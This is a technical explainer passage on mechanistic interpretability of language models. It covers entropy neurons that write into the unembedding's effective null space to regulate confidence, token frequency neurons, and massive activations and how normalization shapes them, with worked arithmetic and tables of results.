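Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The researchers named the neuron an entropy neuron for its effect on this quantity. A neuron in the previous layer had an almost opposite output vector (cosine −0.886), and raising that neuron's activation lowered both the final normalization scale and the entropy.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that fixing an activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the mechanism might be more complicated.

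### How a fixed write can rescale the logits

The final stream vector has a visible part, which the unembedding reads, and an invisible part perpendicular to it, which the unembedding maps almost to zero. Suppose the visible part has length 30, the invisible part is zero, and the logits for three tokens are 5, 3 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 40 to the invisible part, which raises the norm to √(30² + 40²) = 50. The final normalization rescales the whole vector to its standard length, leaving the visible part 30/50 = 0.6 times as long as it would have been without the neuron. This dilution, described earlier, multiplies every logit by 0.6.

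| | Without the write | With the write |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 30 | 50 |
| Logits | 5, 3, 0 | 3, 1.8, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.740, 0.223, 0.037 |
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The top token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.74, and the order of the tokens stays the same. Raising the temperature, a number that divides all logits before the softmax, has the same effect. Multiplying the logits by 0.6 is equivalent to using a temperature of 1.67.

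A single neuron could not scale down the logits by writing to them directly, since it can only add multiples of one fixed vector. Scaling logits of (5, 3, 0) to 60% of their size would require adding (−2, −1.2, 0), but if the logits at the next token were (0, 4, 1), it would require adding (0, −1.6, −0.4). Writing to the part of the residual stream that is invisible to the unembedding avoids this problem because the final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the logits whatever their values.

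The same write can also raise confidence. If earlier blocks have already added to the stream a component of length 40 that points the opposite way, the neuron's write cancels it. The norm then falls from 50 to 30, and the top probability rises from 0.74 back to 0.88. Raising the activation further makes the invisible component grow again, now in the neuron's direction. Such cancellation would explain the neuron that lowers entropy, and perhaps the occasional cases in which the entropy neuron did too, although Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

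LayerNorm adds its learned bias after the division, so the bias's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest, and two tokens with nearly equal logits may swap ranks. RMSNorm has no such bias.

If the effect of entropy neurons depends on the normalization, removing the normalization should eliminate it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that these neurons are inactive in GPT-2 models whose LayerNorm has been removed.

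### The effective null space of the unembedding

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism on ordinary text. They focused on the last feed-forward block because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. In GPT-2 Small, they compared the block's neurons by weight norm and logit variance and picked six with a high norm and very low variance.

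The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A map into so much larger a space has ample room to keep all 768 input directions distinct, so one would not expect it to lose any. To see whether it does, Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Σ holds a singular value for each direction, which is the factor by which the unembedding scales a vector along it. U then turns the scaled coordinates into logits. For example, writing a unit vector along a direction with a singular value of 10 produces a logit vector of length 10, but if the singular value is 0.01, the length is only 0.01 and the logits barely change.

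In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form the effective null space, and all six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. Before the decomposition, the researchers multiplied LayerNorm's gain into the unembedding and subtracted each column's average over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average ensures that a direction that raises all logits equally counts as null, which is correct because it does not change the probabilities.

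Training has thus left about 1.6% of the stream's directions with almost no direct influence on the output. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that dropout contributes to this. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly, and this redundancy makes the unembedding's columns partly dependent on one another. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The unembedding of the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. This fits the hypothesis, but comparing two matrices doesn't establish that dropout produces more entropy neurons. The null directions are also involved in attention sinks.

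For any neuron with output vector w, the share of its length that lies in the effective null space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

where V₀ holds the null directions. The researchers counted 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. A random vector would have a ρ of roughly √(12/768), or 0.125, so values near one are far from chance. They still leave some room for direct effects, because ρ compares lengths. A neuron with a ρ of 0.9 has 44% of its length in visible directions.

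### Freezing the normalization scale

A large ρ shows where a neuron writes, but not how much of its effect passes through the normalization. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with a mediation test. They replaced a neuron's activation a by its average ā over a sample of text, which changes the final stream vector from x to

x′ = x + (ā − a)·w

The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss when the model continues normally from x′. The direct effect is the same average, but with the final LayerNorm dividing x′ by the normalization scale of the original x. As with the three-number vector earlier, freezing the scale leaves only the write's own effect on the logits.

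In the three-token example, suppose the neuron's average activation is zero, so the ablation removes the whole write of length 40. When the normalization scale is recomputed, the logits change from (3, 1.8, 0) to (5, 3, 0). With the scale frozen at its value before the ablation, they stay at (3, 1.8, 0), because the unembedding maps the write to zero. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the total effect passes entirely through the scale.

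The researchers applied the test to the six entropy neurons and 100 random ones, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. To rank all the neurons in the layer, the researchers used the quantity

1 − direct effect / total effect

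as the share that the normalization mediates. They preferred this to measuring the indirect effect on its own, because a neuron with large weights that strongly promotes one token also changes the scale a good deal, and it would look like an entropy neuron on that measure. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest ρ also had the largest mediated share. The two numbers come from different places, ρ from the weights and the mediated share from running the model on text, so their agreement is good evidence for the mechanism.

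Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two sizes of Pythia. In LLaMA2 7B, they defined the effective null space as the 40 directions with the smallest singular values, about 1% of the stream's width. Every model had a group of last-layer neurons that wrote mostly into its effective null space. Ablating these neurons in LLaMA2 7B changed the entropy of the prediction considerably but rarely changed the predicted token.

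The mediated share varied by model, however. It was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where the direct effect was 60% to 70% as large as the total. "Confidence without content" therefore describes at most half of the effect in those two families. Stolfo and colleagues list this variation among their limitations and tentatively attribute it to differences in architecture and training.

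### A hedge against confident errors

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lowering the model's confidence raises the loss a little when its top token is correct and reduces it by more when another token is correct. In the three-token example, the invisible write raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.30 if the top token is correct. The loss falls from 2.13 to 1.50 if the second token is correct, and from 5.13 to 3.30 if the third is.

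If the second token is always right when the top token is wrong, the write lowers the average loss once the top token is wrong more than 21% of the time. The original probabilities imply that it is wrong only 12% of the time. The hedge can therefore help an overconfident model but harms a well-calibrated one, which is presumably why Gurnee and colleagues saw the loss move in both directions.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for this pattern in neuron 2378 of GPT-2 Small's last layer, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. They clipped its activation, lowering any above-average value to the average. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and raised it on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one web text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was strongly active at that point and kept the loss from spiking.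 The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

Repeated text is a natural place for such a hedge. When a passage appears for the second time, a model can usually predict each token from the first occurrence, using attention heads called induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A an induction head attends to that B and raises its probability as the next token. This prediction is usually right but occasionally badly wrong, for example when a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and the next "Mr." introduces somebody else.

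Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, placing a second copy directly after the first. The loss and the entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, though from a level that was already low. Clipping two other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly. In 1,000 web texts that happened to contain a repeated sequence of six tokens, neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%.

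The researchers also traced what activates the neuron. They switched off induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, where many heads attend when inactive. Switching off the strongest induction head lowered the activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the next two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Switching off comparable heads that don't perform induction had little effect.

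The neuron seems to respond to repetition more than to the particular words. When the researchers replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, which erases the information about specific tokens, the activation fell only from 9 to 8. But adding the same average output in the first copy did not switch the neuron on, so the induction heads can't be the only trigger. Their direct contributions to the entropy neurons were also often negative, which suggests that the blocks in between convert the signal.

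### Token frequency neurons

Models can also lower their confidence by changing the logits directly. When the context gives a model little information about the next token, it can still rely on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues checked this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and found that the model's predictions came closer to the overall token frequencies as its uncertainty increased. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

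The researchers then looked for neurons that control this distance. Taking the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracting the average gives a direction in logit space. Moving the logits along it makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. The test resembled the one that froze the scale, but held the logits' component along this frequency direction fixed instead. They ablated a neuron, restored that component to its original value, and checked how much of the change in loss remained. For a handful of last-layer neurons, much of the change disappeared. They called these token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

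A neuron that shifts the logits along the token frequency direction doesn't need the normalization, and it can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose the frequency direction for three tokens is (−1, 0, 1), so the third is the most common. Adding twice this vector to logits of (5, 3, 0) gives (3, 3, 2), which brings the first token level with the second. Multiplying all the logits by 0.6 would keep the tokens in the same order.

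The best-studied example, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, lowers confidence by moving predictions toward the token frequencies when its activation rises. Yet its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model, which on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Suppressing those tokens therefore brings predictions closer to the true frequencies. In repeated text, the same neuron raises confidence, and clipping it raises the entropy. Its fixed effect on the logits flattens some predictions and sharpens others, depending on which tokens they already favor.

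In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons changed the output distribution's distance from the token frequencies more than the token frequency neurons did. The two kinds of neuron therefore differ much more in the path through which they affect the output than in the effect itself. Stolfo and colleagues expect that models have other ways of regulating confidence, and caution that entropy and the distance from the token frequencies are only rough proxies for confidence.

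### Whether the norm carries the information

The arithmetic of the three-token example doesn't support the claim that the model stores its confidence in the norm of the residual stream. In the following table, the visible part always points in the same direction, and only the two lengths vary.

| Visible length | Invisible length | Norm | Factor on the logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
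| 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 120 | 40 | 126 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

An entropy neuron writes mostly to directions that the unembedding ignores, so it changes the logits mainly through the final normalization. Its effect depends on the length of its write relative to the visible part of the residual vector, which the unembedding does read. A write of length 40 cuts the logits by 40% when the visible part has length 30, but by only about 5% when it has length 120. The norm alone therefore doesn't determine the prediction. Doubling both lengths doubles the norm without changing the prediction, and two vectors with the same norm of 50 can give different probabilities.

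The final normalization scales the logits by the cosine of the angle between the stream vector and its visible part. If the visible part has norm 30 and an entropy neuron adds a component of norm 40 in the null space, the vector turns 53 degrees toward the null space. The neuron affects the logits through this change in direction, because the normalization removes the increase in norm.

Changing only the norm has no effect on confidence this late in the network, because it changes both the vector and the divisor. This is consistent with the frozen-scale test, which shows that the effect passes through the normalization scale, because that test changes the divisor while leaving the vector alone. The normalization scale is therefore a mediator when the visible part is held fixed, even though the norm by itself does not cause confidence at this point.

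Entropy neurons, unlike the onion codes of recurrent networks, are therefore not a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. A linear interchange intervention should be able to transfer some of the confidence. Replacing the null-space component of a confident prediction with that of a less confident one would increase the component's norm and flatten the probabilities. Direct logit attribution does miss entropy neurons, because it multiplies a component's write by the unembedding at a fixed scale and so returns a value close to zero for them.

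### Context copying and post-training

The link to induction heads suggested that entropy neurons might restrain a model from copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer from the context (Italy), from memory (France) or with something else (Spain). The researchers mean-ablated the entropy neurons of five models, which made up between 0.07% and 0.2% of the last layer's neurons, and counted how often the source of the answer changed.

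It changed in 0.1% of cases in Pythia-1.4B and 1.0% in Phi-1.5, with the other models in between. These rates are small, but in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B they were higher than the rates for at least 98 of 100 equally sized random sets of neurons. The figures for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B were 91 and 92.5 out of 100. The next table shows the share of answers that switched to the context, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

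| Model | From neither source to context | From memory to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context in favor of knowledge stored in the model. The table supports the claim that they inhibit copying better than the claim that they favor stored knowledge. In four of the five models, ablating the neurons shifted answers to the context mainly when the original answers had come from neither the context nor stored knowledge. Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5 were the only models in which it turned more remembered answers into copied ones than random ablations did.

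The experiment also measures something that entropy neurons should barely affect. The models always output the token with the highest logit, and rescaling the logits doesn't change which token that is. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B use RMSNorm, so no bias can change the order after the division. Any change of answer in these two models has to come from what the selected neurons write into visible directions. Raising the neurons' activations to three standard deviations above average changed the source of the answer in 99.5% of cases in Llama-3-8B, so these visible writes are not negligible at extreme activations. The study is therefore better evidence about the neurons' residual direct effects than about their control of confidence.

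Later results also weaken the original description of entropy neurons as having a large weight norm. In Llama-3-8B, neurons with low logit variance and high ρ have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped weight norm as a criterion. A neuron with small output weights can still add a long vector to the residual stream if its activation is large.

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-trained models often differ from their base versions in confidence and tend to be overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons are responsible. They identified these neurons in Llama and Mistral models by selecting the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norm, then keeping the ten with the lowest logit variance. The base and post-trained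 versions shared most of these neurons, with very similar weight norms and logit variances, so they concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The comparison covered only weights, and a neuron with an unchanged output vector can still lower confidence more or less than before if post-training has changed the inputs that activate it. Even identical activations would have a different effect if the norm of the visible part of the stream had changed. Selecting by weight norm may also have excluded relevant neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, if they resemble those of Llama-3-8B. The comparison does show that post-training leaves the output weights of the selected neurons largely intact. Running the frozen-scale test on a model before and after post-training would show whether these neurons' effect on confidence has changed.

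## Massive activations and what normalization makes of them

In the middle layers of many language models, one or two channels hold values thousands of times larger than a typical value at the first token and sometimes at a few others. Researchers call these values massive activations. Normalization shrinks the other channels at those tokens to nearly zero, a far stronger form of the dilution that entropy neurons cause in the final vector.

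### Sizes, channels and tokens

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation" and defines it as an activation whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same hidden state (the residual stream vectors of all tokens after a given layer).

| Model | Largest absolute values | Median | Channels | Tokens |
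|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or newline |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produces a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. In Llama-2-70B, some values exceed 15,000. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls the tokens where massive values occur spike tokens and the channels where they occur spike channels.

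A given model has the same spike channels for every input, but the architecture doesn't determine which channels they are. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest channels at the spike token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. According to the paper, the threshold of 100 is too high for small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

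Massive activations differ from outlier features, an older term for channels with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which was a spike channel.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the models depend on these massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in Llama-2-7B and layer 4 in Llama-2-13B) and ran the rest of the model normally. They either set the massive activations to zero or set each one to its average over 100 texts. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on the text collections WikiText, C4 and PG-19, and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

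| Model | Condition | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

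Zeroing at most four massive activations left Llama-2-7B no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on these benchmarks. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

The damage is less severe in smaller models but follows the same pattern. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M reduced its accuracy from 41% to 21%. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest reduced accuracy from 63% to 26%. Zeroing random activations changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models.

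The mean replacement shows that the Llama models don't rely on how massive activations vary from one text to another. This variation is small. The largest activation averaged 2,557 in Llama-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in Llama-2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that could just as well be part of the model's weights. But the experiment only tested values within the activations' natural range, so it doesn't show what would happen if they were half as large.

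The zeroing result is harder to interpret because zeroing removes a constant that later layers may rely on and also makes the normalization scale at that token much smaller. Judging by the sizes in the first table, the remaining channels of Llama-2-7B's first token would reach the next block at least five times larger than usual. The collapse therefore shows that the model depends on the massive activations, but not whether it depends on the constant they add or on how much they shrink the other channels.

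### How the values enter and leave the residual stream

Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed massive activations through Llama and Qwen models block by block. In Llama-2-7B, block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the massive activations in a single step. Before that block, the tokens that will carry them have activations no larger than those of other tokens. Later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels, so the values stay nearly constant until block 62 cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

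The residual stream can carry the values this far because pre-norm never resets it. The values are also so large that the middle layers can hardly change the spike token's direction, which is the effect of relative weight described earlier. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest values alone give the first token a norm of about 2,970. A perpendicular write of norm 20 turns a vector of that length by 0.4 degrees, but it would turn a vector of norm 20 by 45 degrees.

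Unlike the middle layers, the cancellation depends on the spike's absolute size. Suppose an experimenter doubled the norm of a spike token halfway through the network, so that a value of 2,500 became 5,000. The middle blocks and the cancelling block would receive almost the same normalized vectors as before, so the cancelling block would still subtract about 2,500, leaving about 2,500 instead of roughly zero. This follows from the arithmetic of pre-norm, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not test it. The remainder would mostly disrupt the last layers and the prediction at the spike token.

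Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report one apparent exception to this life cycle, which they do not explain. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers. The cancelling blocks of Qwen3-8B are also in its last two layers, so the two observations may be related.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron takes two dot products with the normalized input h instead of one. It passes the first through a function called SiLU and multiplies the result by the second:

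activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If g·h is large and positive, the activation is therefore close to (g·h)(u·h). If g and u also point in the same direction, this product is proportional to the square of h's component along that direction, so doubling the component roughly quadruples the activation.

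Sun, Canziani and colleagues found neurons of this kind in the injecting block of Llama-2-7B, with unusually large output weights into the spike channels. They checked that SiLU changes its input little for the spike tokens of this model, and then treated it as the identity. The block's output in channel k becomes a quadratic function of its input:

y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

S_k is a symmetric matrix calculated from the block's weights. For a spike channel, one eigenvalue λ_k is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so the output depends almost entirely on how far h extends along the matching eigenvector s, called the trigger direction.

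With a width of 4,096 and no gain, the normalized input always has a norm of 64. A random vector of that length has a component of about 1 along s, while one aligned with s has a component of 64. If λ_k is 1, the block adds about 1 to channel k for the random vector and 4,096 for the aligned one. A vector 60 degrees from s still has a component of 32, so the block adds 1,024.

Only a few channels have such a large eigenvalue, and nearly all of them share the same trigger direction, so these spike channels become massive together. The ratios between their activations are also the same for every spike token, because the factor (s·h)² is common to all the channels and cancels, leaving only the ratios of their eigenvalues.

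### Why almost any first token is a spike token

A token becomes a spike token if its vector points along s when it reaches the injecting block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position and counted how many developed massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did (99.65%). The lowest share among seven models was 98.40%, in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The same items rarely became spike tokens later in a text. Most items that did not become spike tokens in first position were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, probably because they seldom occurred in training.

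The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it an attention weight of 1 whatever its score. For this token, each attention block therefore multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. At later positions, the block mixes in other tokens. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the early layers' matrices steer first tokens toward the trigger direction.

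Periods and newlines develop massive activations in a similar way to the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's gain vector, so their vectors have larger norms after normalization than those of other tokens. In several early attention heads, they then attend mostly to themselves, much as a first token does.

The rest of the text doesn't matter because the matrix is fixed. That alone doesn't explain why thousands of different embeddings end up near one direction. The matrix must also map most of the vocabulary there, which depends on the trained weights rather than the architecture.

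### What normalization leaves of a spike token

Take two spike tokens in a residual stream only four channels wide:

a = (1000, 2, −1, 3)
b = (1000, −3, 2, 1)

Leaving out the first channel, the vectors have a cosine of −0.36, so they point in quite different directions. Each full vector has a root mean square of about 500, and RMSNorm without gain returns

a → (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006)
b → (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002)

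The cosine between these outputs is 0.99998, so the next block receives practically the same vector for both tokens. If the first entry of a were zero, RMSNorm would return (0, 1.07, −0.53, 1.60), and the other three entries would clearly differ from those of b.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe how normalization generally affects spike tokens, the tokens that carry massive activations. No entry of the normalized vector can exceed the square root of the width, however large the massive activation is. The vector is sparse, since only the spike channels keep appreciable values. It is also nearly the same for all spike tokens, because the ratio between the spike channels is fixed. In Llama-2-7B, average spike-channel values of 2,557 and −1,507 become about 55.1 and −32.5 if the other channels are negligible. The vectors of the model's spike tokens pointed in various directions before the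 injecting block, but the cosines between them were close to 1 after it.

The exact size of a massive activation hardly affects this result. The next table varies the first entry of a.

| First entry of a | First entry after RMSNorm | Last entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.999 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 2.000 | 0.003 |

The output responds strongly to the first entry only while that entry is comparable to the combined length of the other channels, here 3.7. Once the entry is much larger than that, increasing it tenfold barely changes the output in the spike channel.

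This near-constant vector gives later attention blocks a fixed target that they can use to form attention sinks.

### Rival accounts of the origin

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to one layer per model, the massive emergence (ME) layer. In Qwen3-4B, it was layer 7 for many types of input, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. They give a larger role to the gain of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, which lengthens a vector whose large entries lie in high-gain channels. Before layer 7, the first token's vector was about as long as those of other tokens after this normalization. At layer 7 it was far longer because its entries matched the pattern of the gain, and the feed-forward block then amplified it further.

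The paper also describes, without giving figures, the effects of removing parts of the ME layer. Without the normalization before the feed-forward block, the massive activations remained but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, but these faded in deeper layers. This second result fits poorly with the idea that massive activations have a single origin, since some other block must have produced the elevated values.

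Shi and colleagues then tested WeMask, an edit that zeroes some channels of the first token's input to attention, starting with the channels that have the largest gain. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they compared it with zeroing random channels and with zeroing the channels that have the largest values.

| Channels set to zero | PIQA (everyday physics) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 86.7% |
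| Largest gain (WeMask) | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Random | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Largest values | 49.2% | 29.1% |

They attribute the small improvements to a less rigid first token. A simpler explanation is that WeMask mostly spares the massive activations. Zeroing the largest values is as harmful as it was in the Llama models, but when WeMask zeroed 70% of the channels, the average over five benchmarks was 64.6%, compared with 64.4% without it. The average collapsed, to 37.9%, only when all the channels were zeroed. The massive activations therefore probably lie in low-gain channels, which WeMask reaches last. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) does report that outlier channels have small gains.

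In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account, attributing the trigger to a single channel of the feed-forward block's normalized input, which they call the gating channel. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is channel 894 in the second layer. For the first token of one random sequence, this channel had a value of 8.8, while all the others stayed below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, the gating channel's value was between −0.8 and 1.0.

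To test the channel, they fed the block random vectors with a few very large entries. The block produced massive activations when the largest entry was moved to channel 894, but not when it was moved to channel 0 or channel 1742. Larger entries in channel 894 also gave larger outputs, from about 40 to about 400.

Mao and colleagues explain this with a limit. As the value x in one input channel grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. This vector is a weighted sum of neurons' output vectors, excluding neurons whose gates become strongly negative, because SiLU brings their activations close to zero. For channel 894, a single neuron has 99.98% of the total squared weight, and its output vector has the same few large entries as the massive activations. The other five models they examined also had a gating channel, with two or three neurons dominating the output. In three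 of them, the trigger was a large negative value.

Mao and colleagues dispute the near-identity assumption, by which Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced SiLU(g·h) with g·h. They compared the whole block's gate values at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU were the identity, both numbers in the table would be 1.

| Model | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
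| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption holds approximately in only one of the six models, Llama-2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues demonstrated it in the same model, while noting that other models differ in the details.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks from these figures. The test covers all neurons of the block, but the massive activations may depend on only one to three. If SiLU is close to the identity for those few, the spike channels can still follow λ_k(s·h)² even when the whole-block test fails. The limit derived by Mao and colleagues is also quadratic and relies on neurons with large positive gates. A gating channel is a special case of a trigger direction, with nearly all its weight on a single entry, so the remaining dispute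 is whether the trigger is that narrow.

Their intervention on ordinary sentences leaves this open. In Llama-3.2-1B, they overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured the share of attention it received in the next layer. The share was 89% at the original value of 8.8, stayed at about 89% down to −2.5, and dropped to about 46% at −7.5 and below. The paper indicates that the massive activations persist as long as the share stays high, and gives an example at a value of 25. But ordinary tokens have values near zero in this channel and no massive activations. If the first token keeps its massive activations when the channel is set to zero, the rest of its input must be able to trigger them without channel 894.

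The accounts mostly agree on where massive activations begin. For example, block 14 of Qwen3-8B belongs to layer 7, which is that model's ME layer. The accounts differ for Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues place its ME layer at layer 6, while Mao and colleagues locate the injecting block in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B.

### A switch or a graded signal

The magnitude of a massive activation works much like a switch. Once the value is large enough to dominate its token, the following blocks receive a nearly constant vector, and increasing the value further has little effect on them. The mean replacement supports this for the natural range of values, and the arithmetic of RMSNorm implies that it also holds for much larger ones. The large value has this effect by turning the token's vector toward the spike channels, so the effect is not due to the norm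 alone.

The size also seems to depend more on training than on the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the peak size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling weight decay would about halve it.

Massive activations can carry information through where they occur, even though the constant vector has no content of its own. In Llama-2-70B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at numerals such as "2" in certain contexts, for example dates, so whether the vector appears at such a token depends on the text.

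Magnitude does have a graded effect during training, though this doesn't change what a trained model computes from a given text. The gradient passing back through a normalization is inversely proportional to the token's root mean square, so a spike token with a longer vector receives weaker gradients. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested this by removing large channels one at a time from a model with 51 million parameters. The product of gradient norm and root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the damping depends more on the length of the whole vector than on any single massive activation.

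Fahradyan and colleagues propose a graded function in the trained model as well. Near the boundary of one of the linear regions described earlier, a small disturbance can switch a neuron on or off. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a large enough entry keeps the vector at any desired distance from every boundary. In the Shakespeare model, zeroing the four largest activations raised their count of nearby boundaries from 11.7 to 43.1 and reduced the share of predictions that survived a deliberately harmful disturbance of the input from 59% to 2%.

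The proof concerns vectors that the network doesn't normalize. In a pre-norm block, the normalized input has a fixed length, so its distance from a boundary cannot keep growing with the massive activation. Only the influence of the other channels keeps falling, from 0.006 to 0.003 in the last two rows of the table above. The zeroing experiment compares the network with and without its massive activations, so its result would fit equally well if they acted as an on/off switch. Multiplying them by several factors between zero and two would better test whether their magnitude matters.

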